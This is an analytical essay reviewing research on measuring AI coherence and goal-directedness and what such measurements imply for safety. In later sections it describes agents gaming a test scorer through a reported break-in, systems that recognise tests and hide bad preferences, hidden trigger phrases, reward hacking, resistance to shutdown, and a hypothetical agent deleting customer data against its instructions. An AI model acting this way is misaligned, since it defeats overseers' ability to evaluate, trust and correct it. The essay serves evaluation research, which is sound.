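The pacer scored 0 because the random rewards were for rooms. In the posts, each transition has its own random reward instead. The two-room world has four transitions: staying in the kitchen, staying in the hall, and moving in each direction. If the future counts almost as much as the present, the best policy settles into whichever loop has the highest average reward. Going back and forth is the best loop with probability 7/24, so the pacer now scores 7/24 ÷ 1/4 ≈ 1.17. The kitchen-seeker scores 1.42. If only the next minute counts,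 all four policies are equally likely to be optimal and each scores 1.

| Random goals | Kitchen-seeker | Pacer |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for rooms | 2 | 0 |
| Rewards for transitions, distant future counts | 1.42 | 1.17 |
| Rewards for transitions, only the next minute counts | 1 | 1 |

The posts describe uniform random rewards as a provisional choice that others are welcome to replace. This is reasonable for a first proposal, but it lets researchers pick a distribution that gives the answer they want. They should fix the distribution before looking at the policy and report the score under several alternatives.

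*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a measure of how much better a goal predicts a system's actions than random guessing does. It doesn't require a distribution of goals. In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and runs towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction based on wanting cheese has an average log-probability of 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln ½ = −0.69 for guessing, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always runs to the cheese scores 0.69, as does one that always runs away, because avoiding cheese is just as predictable. If the goal is unknown, the measure takes the highest score across a class of possible goals.

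The score still depends on what goals may refer to, as MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the cleaning robot is equally likely to start in either room and makes one decision. The kitchen-seeker scores 0.69 and the pacer 0 if goals may refer only to the room the robot ends up in, and the scores are reversed if goals may refer only to whether it moved. If goals can refer to the robot's own actions, any policy without randomness gets the maximum score, which is the proof about arbitrary rewards in another form. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring a language model's goals with respect to the text it writes would reveal little.

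### The thermostat objection

A thermostat turns the heating on when a room is cold and off when it is warm. In a world with only those two states, its policy has the same form as the kitchen-seeker's, which is to leave the bad state and stay in the good one. The thermostat therefore gets the highest possible score on the first version of the ratio, although few people would say it has aims in any interesting sense.

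One reply is to accept the result. Xu and Rivera, like MacDermott and colleagues, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that a system has a goal to the extent that assuming one helps to predict what it does. Assuming that a thermostat has the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees predicts its behaviour very well. On this view, a high score does not show that a system is intelligent, and whether the score should worry anyone is a separate question.

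Another reply is that richer worlds give a system more chances to show that it has a goal. In MacDermott and colleagues' measure, a single choice between two actions can add at most 0.69 to the score, while a choice between ten can add up to 2.30. But the score adds up over decisions, so a large total may come from one simple behaviour repeated many times. A thermostat that switches correctly 1,000 times could reach 693.

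A thermostat differs from a more capable agent in how it responds when its usual method fails. If someone disconnects the radiator, the thermostat keeps sending the same signal, whereas a person would fetch a heater. A score based on behaviour in one unchanged world can't show this difference. MacDermott and colleagues note that their measure describes behaviour only in the situations a system meets, and that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if an early difference leads them to different parts of the world.

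### Scaling to language models

For a language model, the state is all the text so far. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens, so no classifier can work from a map of the states. Continuous worlds cause a similar difficulty. In CartPole, a game about balancing a pole, a program almost never returns to exactly the same state, so a reward attached to particular states becomes little more than noise. The second post suggests dividing such a world into a limited number of regions.

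Xu and Rivera tried a looser version on Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model. They trained copies of it on school mathematics problems, giving feedback on every token (dense), on ten random tokens per answer, or on one token per answer (sparse). They then gave a classifier the models' internal activations, the numbers the models compute while processing text. On copies trained with a different set of problems, the classifier ranked the three groups in the right order.

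This result shows that the training method leaves a recognisable trace, but it is poor evidence about coherence. Feedback on one random token is not a goal that a model could pursue, and the experiment did not test whether the "sparse" models behaved more consistently. The experiment also dropped the original restriction to behaviour.

### Graded tests combined with probes

A later approach deliberately uses internal evidence, because behaviour alone often can't distinguish a system that lacks a goal from one that lacks the ability to reach it. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as it moved through grids with walls. They showed the model the whole grid in the prompt and told it to reach a goal square, so they could test for one definite goal and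 calculate the best moves.

They changed the task in stages:

| Test | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Larger grids | Optimal moves fell from 97.3% (7 × 7) to 78.7% (15 × 15) |
| Same difficulty | Grid reflected, rotated or transposed, or start and goal swapped | No significant difference |
| Necessary step | A key opens a door on the way to the goal | Reached the goal in 100% of runs |
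| Useless key | A key but no door | Picked up the key in 17% of runs |
| Two equally short routes | A useless key on one of them | Picked up the key in 67.3% of runs |

The reflected and rotated grids are the most useful control, because a model that had only learned to head for one corner would have failed them. The result with the useless key is closer to the thermostat problem. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that this habit sometimes competes with the goal in the prompt. In the grids without a door, 75% of the non-optimal moves were towards the key, but such moves were rare (about 3% of the total), and some random mistakes would also have gone that way. When both routes were equally short, taking the one with the key was not itself a mistake, but the model reached the goal slightly less often than in matching grids without a key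 (71.4% of runs versus 75.5%).

The researchers also hid the parts of the grid that the model had not yet seen. Both GPT-OSS-20B and the more capable GPT-5.1 retraced their steps and walked towards known dead ends. A score based on behaviour would count this as evidence that the models lacked a goal, though poor navigation is a plausible explanation.

To find out what the model represented internally, Arghal and colleagues trained probes to predict the contents of each square from the model's activations. One probe, a small neural network, got about 70% of squares right, and its top predictions for the positions of the agent and the goal were less than two squares off on average. The researchers then treated this decoded map as the model's belief. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the decoded map, which suggests that many mistakes came from an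 inaccurate internal map of the grid.

That figure needs a baseline, because several moves are often optimal at once, and a wrong move will sometimes fit a wrong map by chance. Decoding a map from a different grid and repeating the comparison would show how often this happens. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better (87%) than the decoded map (82.5%), so the map is at best an incomplete record of what the model used. The fit improved when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but this also makes any move more likely to count as correct.

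Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right 66% of the time from activations recorded after the model had reasoned, compared with 42% from those recorded before. It got the first five moves all right more often from the earlier activations, 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would do so 0.1% of the time, but this is a weak baseline because a path through a grid often continues in the same direction. Accuracy in decoding the map of the grid also fell after reasoning, from 75% to 60%. Arghal and colleagues interpret this as a shift from representing the surroundings to choosing the next step.

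None of this shows that the model used the information the probes found. The researchers tested this by replacing some of its activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing them in a single layer, at the positions where the probes worked, had no effect on the moves. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced activations in every layer at once, either at the tokens that described the grid or just before the answer. Replacing everything the model computed about the grid is close to showing it a different grid, so the change is weak evidence that the model used the decoded map.

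## What the measurements would and would not show about safety

Much of the interest in coherence comes from an argument that capable AI systems will become coherent, and that a coherent system with the wrong goals is dangerous. Coherence tests provide evidence about some steps of this argument but almost none about others.

### From coherence to danger

The argument runs as follows:

1. Unless a system acts as if it maximises expected utility, a series of offers can leave it worse off by its own preferences.
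2. Sufficiently capable systems will not accept such a series of offers.
3. They will therefore act as if they maximise expected utility.
4. Systems that do this pursue goals steadily, and most goals give them a reason to gather resources and to stop people from shutting them down or changing them.
5. If a capable system's goals conflict with people's, people are likely to lose.

The usual defence of the first step is the money pump, in which a system with cyclic preferences pays to end up where it started. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* presents this as one of a large family of results, each linking a kind of consistency to the avoidance of a kind of self-defeating behaviour. According to the essay, such results don't determine what a system should want. There are six consistent rankings of three pizza toppings, and any of them avoids the loss. The argument therefore needs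 a separate reason to expect the system's goals to be wrong.

The second step assumes that a system much smarter than its examiners could find any inconsistency they could find, and correct it if the correction was worth the effort. Shah presents this argument in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* before criticising what people infer from it. If this is right, we should expect such a system to score perfectly on tests for cycles, whether its goals are good or bad.

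### Whether incomplete preferences can be exploited

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley rejects the first step, finding that none of the theorems that writers on AI safety cite establishes it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't mention exploitation. Dutch book arguments do, but they restrict only a system's beliefs. The complete class theorem connects avoiding inferior strategies with maximising expected utility, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

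Completeness is the weak point. Thornley uses the term "preferential gap" for a lack of preference between two options, such as when someone can't rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album, even with a dollar added to the egg.

Such gaps also leave a system open to a money pump. Suppose a system prefers A to A−, a slightly worse version of A, but has no preference between B and either of them. It can take A now, or turn it down and choose between B and A−. Since it doesn't prefer A to B, it may turn A down, and since it doesn't prefer B to A−, it may then end up with A− when it could have had A.

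But nothing in its preferences forces it to take A−. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one already turned down. Under this policy, the system takes B, and no series of offers can exploit its gaps. He also argues that the policy never requires the system to act against its preferences, provided that those preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming and it can predict its own later choices. Such a system turns A down only if some later option is not worse than A. Suppose the policy rules out B because B is worse than A, and the system prefers B to the remaining option C. Then C must also be worse than A, so the system would have taken A in the first place. *Let’s look for coherence theorems* states the disputed claim more precisely and argues that it is false in general.

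These objections remove the guarantee that capable systems will have complete preferences, though training might still produce them. The policy also depends on memory. An assistant that starts every conversation afresh has no record of what it turned down in earlier ones, so someone could still exploit it by spreading the offers over two conversations.

A researcher could easily mistake the policy for incoherence. In a fresh conversation, the system might choose B over A− half the time. After turning down A, it would choose B every time. Letting the conversation history change a choice normally counts against a system, but here it protects the system from exploitation. To check whether the system is following the policy, the researcher can compare conversations in which it turned down A with conversations in which it turned down something unrelated.

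Some researchers would like AI systems to have gaps in their preferences. In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) recount that early research failed to find a utility function that would make a system indifferent to shutdown, let it pursue some other goal, and persist if the system could modify itself. They mention preferential gaps as a possible solution, but one that works only if the gaps carry over extremely reliably to new situations. Testing a system built this way would mean looking for incomplete preferences about shutdown, which a forced-choice test can't detect.

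### Coherence without a goal

Shah himself objects to the fourth step. As with the pacing robot, any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that twitches on the floor is then a perfect maximiser, but it has no use for resources and no reason to resist shutdown. So a system can maximise expected utility without pursuing goals in the worrying sense. Shah objects only to the inference from intelligence to goals, and treats the claim that people are likely to build systems with goals as a separate argument.

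*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts this reasoning as technically sound but objects that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that even if coherence rules out no behaviour, it can make some behaviour much more likely.

Her other point is that behaviour can look coherent even when the preferences behind it are not. Suppose an assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership that includes classes they can't attend. An observer could invent a utility function that favours exactly these purchases. But if the assistant is acting on a preference for better memberships and a preference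 for saving money, and weighs them differently in each choice, then it is wasting money by its own standards. The assistant, its developers and its users would then all have a reason to change how it makes these choices.

Grace expects such changes to leave a system close to where it started. If it values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones, it will probably settle on a number such as twelve, and is unlikely to come to want one exact sequence of trades. It would then pursue much the same things with less waste, which makes it more goal-directed. She does not claim to know how strong the pressure to become coherent is. People have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent and still make inconsistent choices between gambles. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also acknowledges that coherence doesn't logically require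 goal-directed behaviour.

Another way to repair the fourth step is to appeal to training. Developers reward many systems for results, such as a program that passes its tests, and a system that keeps returning to its starting point gets less reward. Such training should favour systems with preferences about outcomes over systems with preferences about performing a particular series of movements. This is plausible, but it depends on how developers train their systems and does not follow from any theorem about rational choice.

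Unlike the theorem, this claim can be tested by experiment. Researchers can block a system's usual route to an outcome and see whether it finds another, or offer the same outcome through different actions. If the system keeps reaching the outcome by new means, it is pursuing that outcome in the sense the argument requires. An ordering fitted to one-letter answers is much weaker evidence of such pursuit.

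### Whether an incoherent system has reason to change

The second step assumes that a capable system would want to remove its inconsistencies. Grace doubts this for a system whose preferences really are incoherent. Suppose a system considers an apple worth exactly $1 and also worth exactly $2. It will buy an apple for $2 and sell it for $1, losing a dollar through two trades that it considers fair. It will just as readily buy for $1 and sell for $2. By those valuations, a dollar more or less makes no difference, so the loss gives the system no reason to change them. If it also prefers more money to less, its preferences conflict, but they don't determine which one it should change.

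This matters less if the pressure comes from outside the system. Grace lists two outside sources, developers who select for success and competition between systems. A company whose purchasing agent lost a dollar on every apple would replace or retrain it, regardless of the agent's own view. She also points out that people notice conflicts among their preferences and try to resolve them, so a system trained on human writing might do the same, though that last step is a guess.

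It also matters how a system resolves a conflict. Lucassen and colleagues describe how getting better at long tasks could undo a system's good behaviour. An agent on a long task has a stack of plans, with broad aims at the top and immediate steps at the bottom. To work well, it must notice when a plan is failing and go back to the level above. The researchers suggest that an agent should ideally step back when reconsidering some level of the stack would change what it does next. An agent that applied this rule at every level would also reconsider its broadest aims. Good planning would then lead it to abandon any aim, such as helping its users, that it would reject on reflection.

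To measure stepping back, Lucassen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 quadratic equations that have no simple factors and told them to try factoring first. They recorded when each model switched to the quadratic formula, and also interrupted it at intervals to ask whether it should switch. A model that stepped back at the ideal time would begin to answer "yes" just as it switched. In a separate experiment, they used cycles in preferences to test how strongly reflection pushed the models towards stable preferences. They report that more capable models came closer to the ideal in stepping back but had less stable preferences.

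These models are several generations old, and dropping a failed method in algebra is very different from dropping a commitment to users. But the study suggests that any test of coherence would benefit from measuring the ordering, asking the system to reflect on its priorities, and then measuring the ordering again in the same conversation. If the ordering changes after reflection, it is a poor basis for predicting what an agent will do near the end of a long task.

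### Accidents and wrong goals

Hägele and colleagues found that variation between runs accounted for a larger share of a model's error on longer tasks, and they expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents. In their illustration, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down. On this view, AI systems that steadily pursue goals nobody trained them to have are a smaller part of the problem than the argument from coherence suggests.

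Hägele and colleagues therefore advise researchers to worry relatively more about mistakes in the training objective, including reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward without doing the intended work, and to put relatively less effort into restraining a perfect optimiser. They still regard a badly chosen training goal as dangerous, because a system may pursue it coherently. They also note that their method needs a known target, which limits what it can reveal about hidden or open-ended goals, the kind that the argument from coherence is about.

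Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, replied to the 2023 survey behind this work that a system too erratic to take over the world would also be too erratic to sell. His reply applies to this study too. Developers select systems that get useful work done, which takes both intelligence and coherence, and he suggests treating competence as the product of the two. A system that scores 10 for intelligence and 0.3 for coherence has a competence of 3. Customers will prefer one that scores 6 and 0.8, because its competence is 4.8.

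Graham and colleagues' finding that larger models contradicted themselves less often fits this reply. But customers mainly pay for coherence within a task. An assistant that books flights for one user and fixes code for another needs to stick to each job until it is finished, but it doesn't need an aim that connects the two. Selection for useful work is therefore a good reason to expect long, well-organised effort, but a weaker reason to expect one goal behind everything a system does.

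An agent whose behaviour varies between runs can still do harm in a single run. Suppose an agent does its job in 90 of 100 runs, and in each of the other ten it skilfully pursues a different unauthorised aim for hours. Its failures would look erratic in a comparison of final results, but a victim of any one of them would see a determined attacker. To distinguish these failures from ten cases of distraction, a researcher has to read the record of each failed run and check whether the actions within it served a single aim.

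METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of OpenAI agents had joined a break-in at the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July, apparently mainly to learn how their test's scorer worked. The case shows that current agents are not too erratic to pursue a goal persistently in ways nobody intended.

A single case can't establish how often such incidents happen, because that depends on how many comparable runs passed without one. Hundreds of agents that were exchanging messages don't count as hundreds of independent observations, since one agent's idea could have spread to the rest. An interest in the scorer could come from training that rewards high scores, from the instructions, or from the agents' influence on one another. Repeating the set-up with the agents kept apart, and again with no score at stake, would help separate these explanations.

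### Training for consistency

Ajayi and colleagues want developers to make systems more coherent because they consider coherence necessary for trust. They add that stable commitments could help AI agents cooperate with each other, and they propose using their graded statements as a reward signal in training.

Others fear that coherence would make a future system dangerous. An agent with conflicting aims works against itself, and overseers can notice when an agent contradicts itself. Training that removes these conflicts could make an erratic system with some bad tendencies more effective at acting on them.

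Both sides can be right, because they have different systems in mind. Coherence extends a system's aims to new situations, whether those aims are good or bad. Anyone who trains a system for consistency has to choose between these views, because the training rewards matching answers when only the context changes.

Suppose a model refuses a request for help with a poison in nine of ten wordings. Training it to agree with its own majority answer should lead it to refuse in all ten. But if it had refused in only four, the same training would teach it to help every time. A safer method is to have people check a reference answer, such as the model's refusal of the plain request, and train the model to repeat it when the request is wrapped in a story or comes with a false claim of authority.

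Ajayi and colleagues cite work by Irpan and colleagues in 2025 and Pres and colleagues in 2026 on training of this general kind, aimed at sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions). Ajayi and colleagues take this work as a sign that training for coherence can materially improve a model's behaviour in practice.

Such training suits these cases because people largely agree on the right answer. A user's opinion shouldn't change a model's answer to a sum, and framing a request as a story shouldn't get the model to give a recipe for poison. Many of the value judgements in Ajayi and colleagues' own test, such as those about religion and personal freedom, have no agreed answer. If a model's inconsistency on these reflects disagreements in its training text, a developer who trained it away would be choosing a side, perhaps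 without noticing.

The training can also improve the score without improving much else. A model might learn to give matching answers to paraphrases of a question while its actions in long tasks stay as inconsistent as before. The test should therefore use contexts and kinds of answer that the training did not include.

### Four possible outcomes

Suppose an AI agent manages a company's servers. Its instructions are to keep costs down and never to delete customers' data. Deleting old data would save a lot of money. The agent could turn out in any of four ways:

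| Outcome | Repeated choices and paraphrases | Data or savings? | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent with good aims | consistent | data | keeps the data |
| Coherent with bad aims | consistent | savings | deletes the data |
| Incoherent overall | inconsistent | varies | varies |
| Coherent only in tests | consistent | data | may delete the data |

Counting preference cycles and repeating questions will identify an incoherent agent, provided that the researcher has ruled out noise and position bias. These tests give the same results for two equally coherent agents even if one has good aims and the other has bad aims. The two agents differ in how they rank the options, so the researcher has to look at which option each agent ranks highest and judge whether it should be there. That judgment matters most for safety, and a report that gives only a coherence score omits it.

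An agent may keep customers' data in every test only because no test made deletion profitable. The researcher should therefore test conflicts between aims directly, raising the savings from deletion step by step from $10 to $10 million and checking whether the agent ever deletes the data. Unfamiliar cases are also useful, such as a new kind of storage that the instructions don't mention, because an agent that has only memorised a rule about "deleting files" may find another way to destroy the data.

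Choices in tests can't distinguish the agent with good aims from the one that is coherent only in tests. Telling them apart requires evidence from ordinary use, such as logs of what the agent did with real data, or tests that the agent can't distinguish from real work. An agent with bad aims that recognises tests and hides its preferences will also fall in the last row of the table, so a clean test result does not rule out bad aims in a system capable of this.

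An agent may behave differently in tests and in use without concealing anything, because real sessions are usually longer, involve more tools and contain more irrelevant text. For example, it might delete data in the eighth hour of a session because it has lost track of an instruction given in the first. Repeating the instruction just before the decision should fix that problem, but it would not reliably stop an agent that behaves differently when it believes nobody is checking.

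### When a system recognises a test

A system recognises a test if it can tell from the input that it is not in ordinary use. Many coherence experiments make this easy. For example, few real users ask an assistant to choose between a kayak and an asteroid strike and reply with one letter. Published test questions may also appear in the training data of later models. The agents in the Hugging Face case went further. They took an interest in how the scorer worked, which makes sense only if they represented their situation as one with a score.

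A system that recognises a test may still behave as usual, just as a person may drive as usual with an examiner in the car. Recognition is a problem when it changes how the system behaves. The size of the problem then depends on how often the system recognises tests and how often it mistakes real use for a test.

Suppose an agent recognises 80% of tests and mistakes 10% of real tasks for tests. It never deletes data when it believes it is in a test, and otherwise does so in 5% of the cases where this would save money. The measured rate of deletion is 0.2 × 5% = 1%, while the rate in real use is 0.9 × 5% = 4.5%. If more realistic tests cut recognition to 30%, the measured rate rises to 3.5%, although the agent hasn't changed.

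A researcher can estimate how well a system recognises tests by giving it a mixture of test transcripts and real ones and asking it to sort them. The system could hide this ability by answering badly on purpose, so its written reasoning and internal representations are also useful evidence. Counting how often the reasoning mentions a test gives only a lower limit on how often the system recognises one, because it may do so without writing about it.

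The better experiment keeps the decision the same and varies only the cues about whether it is a test. A researcher presents one decision about deleting data in an obvious test, in a realistic session, and in a realistic session with a note saying it is an exercise. If the system deletes data less often when the note is present, its belief that it is being tested has affected its choice. If the rates are equal, the result is reassuring for cases like these, provided the system believed the realistic session was real.

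### What an average can hide

Suppose an ordering correctly predicts 99.5% of a system's 10,000 choices. If the 50 misses are scattered at random, they are probably noise. But they could all fall among the 100 choices in which one option lets people shut the system down. The ordering would then predict every other choice correctly and do no better than chance on shutdown. The overall accuracy is the same in both cases, but in the second, the system departs from the ordering in the area where that would be most worrying.

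An exception like this can be coherent. The system may rank options by their benefit to users unless its own shutdown is at stake, and then rank them by something else. Tests for cycles may miss the exception because few triples mix options that involve shutdown with options that don't. Measuring error-incoherence will not reveal it either if the system behaves the same way on every run. To detect such exceptions, the researcher has to list the sensitive subjects in advance, include enough choices about each, and report the results for each subject separately.

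Rare triggers are even harder to rule out. If a system behaves well in 3,000 independent trials, a researcher can be 95% confident that its failure rate in such situations is below about 0.1%. A system that handles a million similar requests a day could still fail up to 1,000 times a day. The limit also applies only to situations like those in the trials. If the system misbehaves whenever a particular phrase appears, and no trial included that phrase, the results put no limit on how often such failures occur when it does appear.

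More trials of the same kind won't solve this. It is more useful to search for inputs that cause failures, or to look inside the model for representations that become active in only a few situations. These methods can prove that an exception exists, but they can't rule one out.

### What a reader may infer from a report

The table lists findings that a report on an AI system might contain.

| Finding | What it supports | What it does not support | Further evidence needed |
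|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly any cycles in forced choices | One ordering fits these options in this format | The system has goals, or its aims are good | Content of the ranking; tasks in which the system must carry out its choice |
| Many cycles after controls for noise and position | No single ordering explains these choices | The system is harmless | Records of individual runs; tests within one role |
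| Preferences predict choices in a new category | The same priorities apply beyond the original options | They apply to every category, or under pressure | More categories; larger incentives to break the pattern |
| High error-incoherence | Much of the remaining error varies between runs | Errors are frequent, or each failed run is aimless | Total error; the purpose of the actions in failed runs |
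| Stated aims match choices | The statements are useful for predicting similar choices | The statements are honest | Questions asked where the system has nothing to gain; evidence from its internal state |
| The same unrequested outcome in many unrelated tasks | The system may have an aim of its own | How often this happens in ordinary use | Controls for instructions and ability; the usual route blocked |
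| One serious incident | Such behaviour is possible in that set-up | Its frequency, its cause or a lasting goal | Number of comparable runs; repeats with one condition changed |
| Higher coherence after training | Answers agree more often in the contexts tested | The system's aims have improved | Which answers became consistent; contexts absent from the training |
| No harmful act in 3,000 trials | A rate below about 0.1% in similar situations | Safety in ordinary use, or the absence of a rare trigger | Tests that the system can't recognise; deliberate searches for failures; logs from real use |
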